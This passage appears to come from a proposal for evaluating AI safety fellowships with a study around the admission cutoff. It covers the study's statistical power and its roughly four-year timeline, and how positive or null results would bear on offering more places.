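With a first stage of 80 points, this study could detect an effect of about 11 or 12 percentage points on working in AI safety, or slightly less than two extra months in the field. It could detect an increase in the share who lead research only if the fellowships roughly doubled that share. The last results would arrive about four years after the study began, which is too late for someone who shares Kidd's view of how little time remains. Programmes with complete records could add earlier rounds and get a rough answer within months.

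A clearly positive result would support offering a few more places, provided the field needs more people at the level of applicants near the cutoff. A precise estimate near zero would suggest that these applicants do about as well without the fellowship. The study could not show whether the strongest fellows benefited, whether fellows displaced other researchers, or whether the fellows' research was good.
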